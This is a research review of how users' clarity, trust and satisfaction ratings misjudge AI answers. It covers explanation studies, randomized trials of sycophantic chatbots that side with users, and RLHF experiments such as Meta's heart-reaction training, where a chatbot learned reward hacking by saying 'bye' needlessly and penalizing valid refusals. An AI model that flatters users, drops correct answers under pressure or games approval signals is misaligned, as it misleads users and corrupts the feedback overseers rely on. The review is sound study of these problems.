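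If a test of understanding asks people to predict an AI's output and is badly designed, they can pass it without understanding the AI. If the AI is right 85 percent of the time, someone who ignores its explanations and works out the correct answers will predict its output 85 percent of the time. Some explanations also state the output they are supposed to explain. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, dealt with both problems by including as many wrong outputs as right ones and testing people on cases that the explanations did not cover.

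A comprehension test doesn't show whether an answer is true, since a user can perfectly understand a wrong one.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices and natural phenomena. People lowered their ratings after having to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It is weaker for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for procedures, such as baking. Clarity ratings may therefore be more reliable for step-by-step instructions than for answers about why something happens.

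*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) lists several likely causes. People who can name a system's parts tend to assume they know how the parts work together. People also overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen and have little practice in explaining complicated things. Finally, it is hard to say what a complete explanation would contain, so people can't check their understanding as easily as they can check whether they know a capital.

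Fluent writing probably adds to the illusion of understanding. A reader who never has to stop or reread gets no signal that something is missing, and an oversimplified account can read as smoothly as a good one.

Chromik and colleagues tested the illusion with an AI that predicted whether borrowers would default. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, in which red or blue shading showed how much each detail had raised or lowered the predicted risk. They first rated their understanding of the AI, then rated it again after writing an explanation of how it worked, after taking an eight-question test, and after seeing their results. A moderator guided 40 people through the study by video call, and 107 others did it alone online.

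| Average rating of own understanding (1–7) | With a moderator | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing any explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

People working alone got 2.66 of the eight questions right on average, and people with a moderator got 2.85. Guessing would have given 1.86, so the group with a moderator was only about 16 percent of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

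The final drop in the ratings is weaker evidence of an illusion than the test scores are, because almost anyone who learns they got three out of eight will lower their rating. The original ratings may also have been less inflated than they look. The researchers had told participants that a 4 meant understanding which features mattered more than others, and someone could understand that and still fail to place an applicant's risk within the correct 20-point range.

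Writing an explanation led 48 percent of people with a moderator to lower their rating, but only 25 percent of those working alone. The people working alone had also spent less than half as long exploring the explanations. Asking chatbot users to summarize an answer before rating it might therefore do little to correct their ratings, since most users also work alone and many are in a hurry.

### Explanations with no content

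An explanation can seem satisfying even if it contains no information. In a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library copier to let her go first. When the request was small, 60 percent agreed if she gave no reason, 94 percent if she said she was in a rush, and 93 percent if she said she had to make copies, which they could have guessed.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested explanations in a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. Ten got no explanations, ten got real ones, and ten got "placebic" ones, which conveyed no information. One placebic explanation was that the app needed the mother's details because they were necessary for the algorithm.

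| People who agreed, out of 10 | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they had understood how the app processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Felt the explanations had made the algorithm more understandable | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |

The app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did.

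With ten people per group, the study is too small to show whether real explanations felt clearer than empty ones, but a gap as large as 8 against 2 would rarely arise by chance. The real explanations also lacked detail. They covered what the app calculated, such as body mass index and its own certainty, but not how it used those numbers to suggest a meal. A more thorough explanation might have done better.

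Other experiments suggest that people do not accept just any explanation. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image-recognition system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, participants guessed whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI's advice when it came with a plausible-sounding explanation that didn't reflect how the AI worked than when it came with no explanation. Because these studies measured perceived accuracy and behavior, we can't tell from them whether the explanations felt clear.

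### Explanation ratings and prediction accuracy

Hase and Bansal asked whether highly rated explanations are the ones that help people predict what an AI will do. In 39 tests, undergraduates predicted the output of AI systems that judged whether a movie review was positive or whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers compared five methods of generating explanations. Participants rated explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?"

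The ratings did not predict whether people answered correctly. For movie reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points. For incomes, the range was −2.6 to 5.3. Both ranges include zero, but they also include effects large enough to matter. If accuracy rose by five percentage points with each extra point on the scale, people would do about 15 percentage points better with explanations they rated 6 than with those they rated 3. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that they have not ruled out a link.

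The methods' average ratings only partly matched how much they improved users' predictions. For income data, the highest-rated method, at 5.36, was also the only one that clearly improved predictions, by 11 percentage points. But the second-highest, a combination of the other four methods rated 5.10, improved them by only 0.3 points, with a margin of error of about ten points.

One of their examples shows that an explanation can be easy to follow and still not help people predict what an AI will do. It gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason an AI had classed a movie review as positive. The researchers then replaced that word with "teary" and changed two others. The explanation didn't show how the AI would class the review without "bittersweet", and across all the methods only 7 of 13 predictions for this review were right.

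### Ratings of understanding when the AI is wrong

Two explanations can get the same ratings even if one makes errors much easier to notice. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), people judged from photographs whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate of food, with recommendations from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. For half of the questions, 65 participants saw photographs of four plates that the AI identified as similar, and for the other half they saw a list of ingredients it had recognized.

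| | Similar photographs | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |

After each question, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they understood how the AI made its recommendation. These ratings did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation. Overall accuracy barely differed either, at about 74 and 73 percent by these figures, because the AI was usually right. An operator who chose by trust would have picked the ingredient list, which 63 percent of participants also preferred, even though it was worse for catching errors.

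The ratings of understanding were still somewhat informative. They averaged 3.84 out of 5 when people had explanations and 3.67 when they had only recommendations, and accuracy was also higher with explanations (74 percent compared with 68 percent).

A test of understanding could also have misled the operator. In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions instead of making their own. They got 64 percent right with either kind of explanation, and this time they trusted the AI more with the photographs. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study an explanation to predict an AI's decision, but can ignore it when making their own. Asking people to think aloud also seemed to change their behavior. Of 11 people who made their own decisions this way, 8 preferred the photographs. A good test should therefore resemble the way people will use the system.

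### Studies with language models

Language models can explain wrong answers as fluently as right ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer to a quiz question was correct. Participants read the model's explanation but didn't see its internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers.

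Given one correct and one wrong answer, people who saw ordinary explanations would be more confident in the correct one about 59 or 60 percent of the time, only slightly better than chance. The models' internal confidence would favor the correct answer about 75 to 78 percent of the time, so the models had useful information that their explanations didn't convey.

The researchers also varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Some answers came with only a phrase such as "I am sure". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Across all the models, the figure for telling them apart was 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent with only the phrase. A developer who tested explanation length by asking users how confident they felt would conclude that longer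 explanations were better.

Participants rated their confidence in the answer, not its clarity, and they knew little about the subjects. When they overruled a model on a multiple-choice question, they were right only 33 percent of the time. People who know more about a subject might learn more from a long explanation.

The certainty the model expressed also strongly affected people's confidence, which was much lower for explanations that began with "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues counted only responses to explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at distinguishing right from wrong answers. However, their own answers to the questions didn't become more accurate.

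In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, one group saw an explanation that only restated the AI's verdict and its certainty, both of which were already on the screen. They rated its usefulness at 4.70 out of 7, while people who saw reasons for the verdict rated theirs at 5.12. But the group that saw reasons accepted 39 percent of the wrong verdicts and the group that saw the restatement accepted 36 percent, which is not a significant difference. The reasons also seem to have made people check less. Of those who saw reasons, 57 percent opened all the documents behind the verdicts, compared with 83 percent of those who saw only the restatement.

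Average usefulness ratings across all groups fell from 5.30 to 4.56 when the AI was wrong. This counts in favor of user ratings, but participants had the relevant documents in front of them, and some noticed that the explanations contradicted the documents. Most chatbot users don't check that carefully. Even with the documents, participants rated explanations of wrong verdicts above the midpoint of the scale.

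*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the thesis that includes this experiment, distinguishes between an explanation's plausibility, utility and faithfulness. A plausible explanation seems coherent and understandable to people, a useful one helps them achieve their goal, and a faithful one reflects how the model reached its output. A clarity rating mainly measures plausibility. If a model gives a tidy reason for an answer it reached in some other way, readers usually can't tell from the text.

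### The physics teaching experiment

People can misjudge how much they have learned. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, randomly assigned students in introductory college physics to active classes or to lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors. Both groups received the same content and handouts. Students in the active classes learned more but felt that they had learned less.

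The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning* describes an experiment with almost 150 Harvard undergraduates, which had the same result when repeated the following semester. The students who heard lectures agreed more strongly with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this lecture", and found the lectures easier to follow. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements in general, can't easily explain the difference, because both groups rated the same kind of statement and students were randomly assigned to them.

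Students may take the struggle of working things out as a sign that they aren't learning, and a smooth lecture spares them that struggle. Deslauriers and McCarty, in *Are students learning as much as they think they are*, advise teachers to tell students that the struggle is a sign of deep learning. A chatbot that asks a student to attempt the next step could likewise get worse ratings than one that gives her a polished solution, even if it teaches her more.

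People don't always prefer the format that teaches them less. In a later randomized trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt they had learned more from active sessions than from lectures. The researchers suggest that more advanced students may be better at judging their own learning, though the different subject matter could also explain the result. An operator therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming the answers users find easiest are the worst.

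### "Unclear" and "clear but wrong"

Low clarity ratings are often informative. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people's ratings of how easy an explanation was to understand matched how well they understood the information it stated. For example, they found a description of a model's architecture hard to understand and did poorly on questions about it. Users who call an answer unclear can also point out a confusing sentence that an expert might read without noticing a problem.

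Clarity also matters in itself, because someone who can't follow an accurate answer about a housing benefit may give up on a claim they are entitled to make.

High ratings are less informative because people often don't notice what an explanation leaves out. In the same study, people had a good understanding of the information stated in the explanations they found easiest, but did poorly on questions about information those explanations left out. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) warns that people are especially likely to misread explanations whose limits are hard to see. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes the common mistake of treating the explanation of a single decision as a rule for the whole system. A rejected loan applicant might learn that her short credit history counted against her and wrongly conclude that the AI rejects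 everyone with a short history.

A low clarity rating can be much more informative than a high one. Suppose 1,000 people read an answer, and 700 understand it, 100 know they are confused, and 200 misunderstand it without noticing. If 90 percent of the confused readers and 5 percent of everyone else rate the answer unclear, there will be 135 unclear ratings, 100 of them (74 percent) from readers who did not understand it. Of the 865 readers who rate it clear, 200 (23 percent) did not understand it either. Among all readers the figure is 30 percent, so an unclear rating changes the estimate far more than a clear one.

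The operator might then rewrite the answer so that the 100 confused readers understand it. The share who call it clear would rise from 86.5 to 95 percent, but 200 people would still misunderstand it. If the rewrite made the answer easier to follow by leaving out an important exception, even more people could misunderstand it while the ratings improved.

An answer that is clear but wrong is even harder to catch, because the reader may have understood every word and an explanation can make the error more persuasive. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that such systems can strengthen people's belief in misinformation. A user who has read a convincing argument for a false claim has no reason to mark it as unclear.

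## Randomized trials of how sycophantic AI affects users' ratings

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant whether she was right to skip her sister's wedding. She can't look up the answer, and a reply that takes her side will probably seem clear and convincing. Researchers can therefore use sycophancy to test trust ratings directly, by randomly assigning people to two versions of the same model, only one of which is instructed to affirm users. If ratings reflect the quality of the advice, unwarranted affirmation should lower them.

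These trials used questionnaires about trust, quality, satisfaction or helpfulness, and none counted thumbs-up reactions. A thumbs up is probably closest to a quality or satisfaction rating, since all three are overall judgments of something the user has just read. In a product, though, users choose which answers to rate.

### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 US participants. An October 2025 preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two of them and describes the methods in more detail.

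In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where posters ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged all four posters to be in the wrong, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had sided with them. Some participants read GPT-4o's reply, while others read a reply in the same style that agreed with the forum.

In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

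Participants then rated the AI from 0 to 7 on ten qualities. Four of them (dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous) made up a score for performance trust. The other six, which included being truthful, being considerate and having integrity, made up a score for moral trust.

| Change when the AI was sycophantic | Written dilemmas (804 people) | Live conversations (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
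| Belief in having been right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Performance trust | +6% | +8% |
| Moral trust | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |

In the live conversations, users rated the quality of the sycophantic version 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale, which is about a third of a standard deviation, judging from the published interval. If one user were picked at random from each version, the user of the sycophantic version would therefore give the higher rating only about 59 percent of the time. An operator comparing averages over hundreds of users would still conclude that the sycophantic version was better.

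Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. They apologized or admitted fault in 75 percent of letters after critical replies and 50 percent after sycophantic ones. Few seem to have recognized the flattery, since they described the sycophantic AI as objective or fair about as often as the critical one.

The remaining experiment, with 801 people, presented the same replies as coming from either a human or an AI. Attributing a reply to an AI lowered moral trust by about 1.1 points and performance trust by about 0.6, but did not significantly change how much the reply swayed people's judgment of the dispute. An operator who saw trust fall after adding an "AI-generated" label might wrongly expect users to be harder to mislead.

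The written dilemmas are better evidence that users give higher ratings to bad advice, because the forum's verdict is an outside standard, though the forum heard only one side. The live conversations had no such standard. The researchers chose the AI's verdict before anyone described a conflict, so the AI presumably praised some people who had behaved badly and condemned some who had done nothing wrong. Those who had done nothing wrong may have been reasonable in not wanting to apologize.

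### Comparisons with neutral and default versions

The AI in these experiments sided either with the user or against them, so people may have rated the sycophantic version higher because they enjoyed its approval or because they disliked being blamed by the other version. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version, though they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

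*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic GPT-4o with a version that presented several perspectives without taking a side, across five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants. A second pass through the model removed any validating language from the neutral replies, and both versions had the same instructions on tone.

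In one study, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two versions of the AI. They rated the sycophantic version 0.54 standard deviations higher on emotional support, 0.73 higher on making them feel validated, and 0.39 higher on giving them certainty. Affirmation therefore raised ratings even when the alternative blamed nobody. Ratings of practical advice and new perspectives differed by only 0.07 standard deviations between versions, which was not significant. Asking narrowly about information avoided most of the inflation, but the answers did not indicate a problem either.

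In another study, 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of an AI without knowing which was which. Asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice had given the most useful advice. Each conversation had only three exchanges, so people had little chance to find out whether any of the advice was useful.

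The neutral comparison also casts some doubt on the size of the harm. In an additional study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who had one conversation with the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who talked with the neutral AI. Part of the large effect on judgment in the earlier experiments may therefore come from the critical AI making people reconsider. However, the studies measured different outcomes, so their results don't contradict each other.

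Most people do not use a neutral assistant. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini's default behavior with three modified versions. They told one to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, and made another mildly sycophantic and the third strongly sycophantic. They first tested all four on factual questions, with a simulated user who repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard, with one of the versions.

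| | Accuracy-first | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after pushback | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Correct without pushback (separate test) | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |

People rated the accuracy-first version lowest on respect and satisfaction. Their trust in it averaged 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the default. The two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from the default on any of these ratings.

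If this pattern holds for real products, an operator monitoring trust would see it fall by about half a point after making its assistant less sycophantic, but might see no change after letting sycophancy get much worse. However, with about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a quarter-point difference between the default and sycophantic versions.

The low ratings also don't show that people prefer falsehoods, because the policy questions had no correct answers and participants never saw the accuracy-first version get more facts right. They may have disliked how it phrased its disagreement rather than the disagreement itself, and Naveed and Fain did not vary the two separately. The version's resistance to pressure also didn't always help users. In a companion study, 198 people revised emails using feedback from one of the four versions, and the final emails were about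 equally good across versions.

### Immediate approval and later outcomes

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the appeal of flattery fades as users learn to discount it. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to a control group without AI. Those given an AI talked to it 12 times over three weeks. The suggested topics involved possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do harm.

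Users did not learn to discount the AI's sycophancy over the three weeks. Throughout, people with the sycophantic AI found their conversations more helpful, felt better afterward and intended more strongly to act on the advice than people with the neutral AI did. They also became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the AI as from close friends and family.

The sycophantic version did not later make people feel more understood by others or more intellectually humble than the neutral version did, and emotional well-being was similar in the two groups. Satisfaction with real-world social interactions was lower in the sycophantic group, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, although both groups spent about as much time with others. The difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory.

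The initial appeal did fade in a trial of a related behavior. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied "relationship-seeking" AI, which jokes, expresses emotions and presents itself as a friend. An AI can do this without agreeing with the user, so the trial is only indirect evidence about sycophancy. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make the behavior stronger or weaker, and 2,028 UK adults each talked to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks.

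After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions of the AI 11 points more engaging, on a scale of 0 to 100, than versions that avoided forming a relationship. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings fell for the relationship-seeking versions and rose for the others. A single-conversation test would have overstated the later difference almost threefold.

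By contrast, participants' sadness at ending the conversations increased over the month, and it increased faster with the relationship-seeking versions. After four weeks, those versions had no detectable benefit for emotional or social health. About 23 percent of all participants came to like their AI less while becoming more attached to it. An operator who tracked only whether people came back might mistake that attachment for satisfaction.

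Helpfulness ratings were more stable. The relationship-seeking and more formal versions differed by only 0.2 points out of 100, and the difference did not change significantly over the month. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, users found the sycophantic AI more helpful, even though all versions had the same instructions on tone. One possible explanation is that agreeing with users inflates helpfulness ratings but friendliness alone does not. The trials used different models and topics, so this explanation needs a direct test. If it is right, waiting a few weeks before asking for ratings would reduce the effect of friendliness but not the effect of agreement.

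Users can also feel that advice helped them without being better off than people who discussed something else. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Some discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75 percent of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the AI's advice. Even for the most severe issues, the figure was 62 percent.

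Participants rated, on a five-point scale, how much better the advice had made them feel. Those who had followed it gave ratings about one point higher than those who hadn't, and the gap was just as large in the hobby group. Well-being was slightly lower in the personal-advice group than in the hobby group right after the conversation, but did not differ between them at the follow-up.

This trial did not vary sycophancy, so it can't show that flattery made advice worse. In exploratory analyses, people were more likely to follow advice from conversations with more flattery, but an overall measure of sycophancy was not clearly related to whether they followed it. The hobby group is the most relevant part of the trial for ratings, because without it, an operator could have seen that most users followed the advice and that those who did felt better, and wrongly credited the personal advice with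 improving their well-being.

### When users trust a flatterer less

Some experiments found the opposite effect on trust. In Carro (2024), *Flattering to Deceive*, 100 people answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used ordinary ChatGPT and half used a version that always agreed with them. Trust rose among users of the ordinary version and fell among users of the sycophantic one. But the fall was statistically significant only among people who learned the correct answers after each question.

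That fits the experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which students lowered their ratings of an always-wrong AI much more when they got feedback. But it is weak evidence that feedback was necessary, because each subgroup had only about 25 people. Carro also excluded 41 percent of the original participants, in some cases because the sycophantic model had given accurate answers despite its instructions.

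Of the people who received no feedback, 16 followed the sycophantic AI on all three questions, yet 15 of them said its answers were unreliable or inaccurate. Because the AI always agreed with them, following it only meant keeping their own answers, so in this case the trust questions were more informative than their behavior.

The effect of agreement on trust also depends on tone. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with an AI that either kept a balanced position or moved toward the user's, and either complimented the user or stayed neutral in tone. Moving toward the user's opinion made the AI seem less authentic and lowered trust when it complimented users, but made it seem more authentic and raised trust when its tone was neutral. Compliments may make users suspect that the AI is agreeing to please them, whereas without compliments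 they may take its agreement as independent judgment.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments with written dilemmas. When replies had a neutral, machine-like tone, participants rated sycophantic ones about 0.6 points higher on moral trust than critical ones. A warm, chatty tone appears to have almost eliminated that advantage, though this result only just reached statistical significance.

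The strength of the behavior is a less dependable warning sign. Kirk and colleagues found that people liked the most relationship-seeking version less than a moderate one. But in the policy discussions, people rated the strongly sycophantic version an average of 4.47 out of 5 for respect, though it abandoned nearly all its correct answers under pressure in the factual test.

*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when its reasons were bad. A sycophantic answer is harder to reject when its reasons are plausible. Even users who recognize flattery may not lower their ratings. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which computer-generated flattery improved people's evaluations even when they knew it was insincere or inaccurate.

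Ratings are therefore most likely to expose sycophancy when users can check the facts or when the flattery is clumsy. They are least likely to do so on personal or political questions, where the AI can agree politely and there is no established answer to check against. An operator that removed the compliments but kept the agreement could increase users' trust while the advice stayed just as bad.

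### Whether a high rating is a mistake

Defenders of these ratings can object that people may reasonably value affirmation. Someone who has had a terrible day at work may want sympathy, and if an AI provides it, a high satisfaction rating is accurate. The people who chose the sycophantic AI because they felt it understood them best were reporting a real experience, and outsiders have no obvious authority to say they should have wanted something else.

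The objection applies to some questions but not others. An AI that takes the user's side may well deserve a higher score for being considerate, which is one of the six moral trust items, but that doesn't make it more truthful. Performance trust also rose, even though none of its items, such as "capable" or "meticulous", describes emotional support. Du and colleagues distinguish empathy, which involves understanding a person's situation and feelings, from uncritical agreement. An assistant can acknowledge that the user's sister hurt her without telling her that she was right to skip the wedding.

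A subtler defense is that it can be rational to trust someone more because they agree with you. Suppose a user is 80 percent sure she was right to skip a wedding. She thinks the assistant is equally likely to be a good judge, which gets such questions right 90 percent of the time, or a poor one, which gets them right half the time. A good judge would agree with her with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and a poor one with probability 0.5. If the assistant agrees, she should raise her estimate that it is a good judge from 50 to about 60 percent. If it disagrees, she should lower it to about 34 percent.

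Her reasoning is sound, but she assumes the assistant might have disagreed. If she knew it agreed with everyone, she would learn nothing from its agreement, and her estimate should stay at 50 percent. She is mistaken about how the assistant works, and she can't discover this from a single conversation in which it agrees with her.

Even without that mistake, her rating would depend partly on whether she was right, because an honest assistant gains trust by agreeing with users who are right and loses it by disagreeing with users who are wrong. Users who are wrong need that disagreement most, so an overseer who treats their low ratings as evidence of bad advice will penalize the assistant for correcting them.

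## Experiments that train AI systems on user approval

Suppose a user was wrong to skip her sister's wedding, and she gives a low rating to an assistant that says so. If the developer trains the assistant on such ratings, it will become less likely to tell users the truth.

Researchers have trained systems on heart reactions, thumbs ratings, users' replies and raters' judgments, but apparently not on answers to questions about trust or clarity. Training on those answers would reward flattery in the same way, since flattery also raises stated trust, but the effect could be much larger or smaller.

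### How ratings change a system

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces to work published between 2017 and 2022. Developers ask people to compare answers because it is hard to write a formula for a good one.

The process starts with people choosing the better of two answers to the same prompt. The developer then trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*, so that the scores reproduce those choices. In the standard Bradley–Terry model:

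*probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))*

An answer that scores one point higher should win about 73 percent of comparisons. When users react with hearts or thumbs, they normally see only one answer, so the developer instead trains the reward model to estimate the probability that an answer will get that reaction.

Finally, the system writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the system from drifting too far from its original behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the ideal result of this step:

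*new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)*

Here β is the strength of the training. Suppose an assistant agrees with a user's false claim 20 percent of the time, and agreeing earns one point more than correcting her. After training, the assistant will agree 40 percent of the time if β is 1 and 65 percent if β is 2. If it had agreed only 1 percent of the time before training, those figures would be about 3 and 7 percent. If correcting the user earned the extra point, agreement would fall. Training of this kind therefore amplifies whichever of the system's existing tendencies the ratings favor.

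### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, approval should become a worse measure of quality once a developer trains a system to win it. Training moves the system away from the ordinary answers that the reward model learned from and toward unusually high-scoring ones. Some of these score highly only because of errors by the reward model or the users. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a reward model can fit the existing data well and still be a bad training target. Such training can produce repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated answers.

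If the reward model wrongly predicts what users like, a developer can find out by showing the new answers to more users. But if users like bad answers, collecting more of their ratings will only confirm the mistake.

### Picking the best-rated of 16 answers

A simple form of optimization is to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest rating. Suppose that *rating = quality + bias*, where quality and bias are independent and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The rating then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so picking the best-rated of 16 answers raises the rating by about 2.5 on average, with half of the increase coming from quality and half from bias.

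In general, the gain in quality is:

*1.77 × covariance of quality and rating / standard deviation of rating*

The covariance is positive when better answers tend to get higher ratings. It can be negative if bias varies more than quality and favors the worse answers most.

| Average change from picking the best-rated of 16 | Rating | Quality | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias varies as much as quality, unrelated to it | +2.50 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
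| Bias varies twice as much, unrelated to quality | +3.95 | +0.79 | +3.16 |
| Bias varies twice as much, correlation with quality −0.6 | +2.85 | −0.22 | +3.07 |

The ratings improve more in the last row than in the first, but the answers get worse. This happens at any correlation below −0.5 when bias varies twice as much as quality, and it can't happen in this model when bias varies less than quality.

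A strong negative correlation between user ratings and accuracy is most plausible when the user is mistaken, because answers that agree with her are then wrong. When she is right, answers that agree with her are correct. Training on the same kind of ratings could therefore improve an assistant on some questions and make it worse on others.

When scores follow a bell curve, choosing from 64 answers instead of 16 only makes the same effect larger. Real scores can be less predictable, and Shapira and colleagues show that a few rare answers with extreme scores can reverse the effect as training gets stronger. A developer could therefore see no increase in sycophancy in a mild trial run and still get one from the full training.

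### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot on heart reactions that people had left on Meta AI's answers. Users have to long-press a message to leave a heart, and only about 0.1 percent of messages got one. The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs up partly because hearts correlated more strongly with whether new users were still active in their second week.

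They trained a reward model on a million examples, including 100,000 with hearts, to predict whether an answer would get a heart. Given one new answer with a heart and one without, it would score the one with the heart higher 85 percent of the time. They also checked it against ten versions of the chatbot that they had not trained to earn hearts. The reward model's average score for each version correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts when that version went live.

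The researchers then trained three versions that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. All three also had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, as judged by a reward model trained on expert raters' choices, and 0.3 on safety. Each version answered at least a million live prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
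| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The rise in hearts is large in relative terms, but hearts are rare. In a million messages, the baseline would receive about 1,000 hearts and the aggressive version about 1,280. Training changed the tone of the chatbot's answers in general but added fewer than three hearts per 10,000 messages.

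Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4 percent in the moderate version and 16 percent in the aggressive one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. The aggressive version's score dropped by 0.25 points, which by the Bradley–Terry formula means that raters would prefer its answer to the baseline's about 44 percent of the time, a noticeable loss. The loss was small for the moderate version, whose answer they would prefer about 48 percent of the time.

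The farewells are a clear case of reward hacking. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye for no reason, and when one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

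But the extra goodbyes can explain only a small part of the increase in hearts. If a "bye" doubles the chance of a heart, raising the share of such replies from 0.72 to 2.8 percent would increase the heart rate by about 2 percent, but the actual increase was 28 percent. Most of it probably came from the more cheerful tone the researchers noticed. The heart rate rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Banning the word "bye" would remove the most obvious change in the replies but leave most of the increase in hearts.

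The reward model also gave low scores to some valid refusals, because users rarely react well to being refused. Filtering such examples out of the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to offset this. Safety violations still rose by more than a point at both weights, though the report gives no margin of error for them.

### What the 0.95 correlation covers

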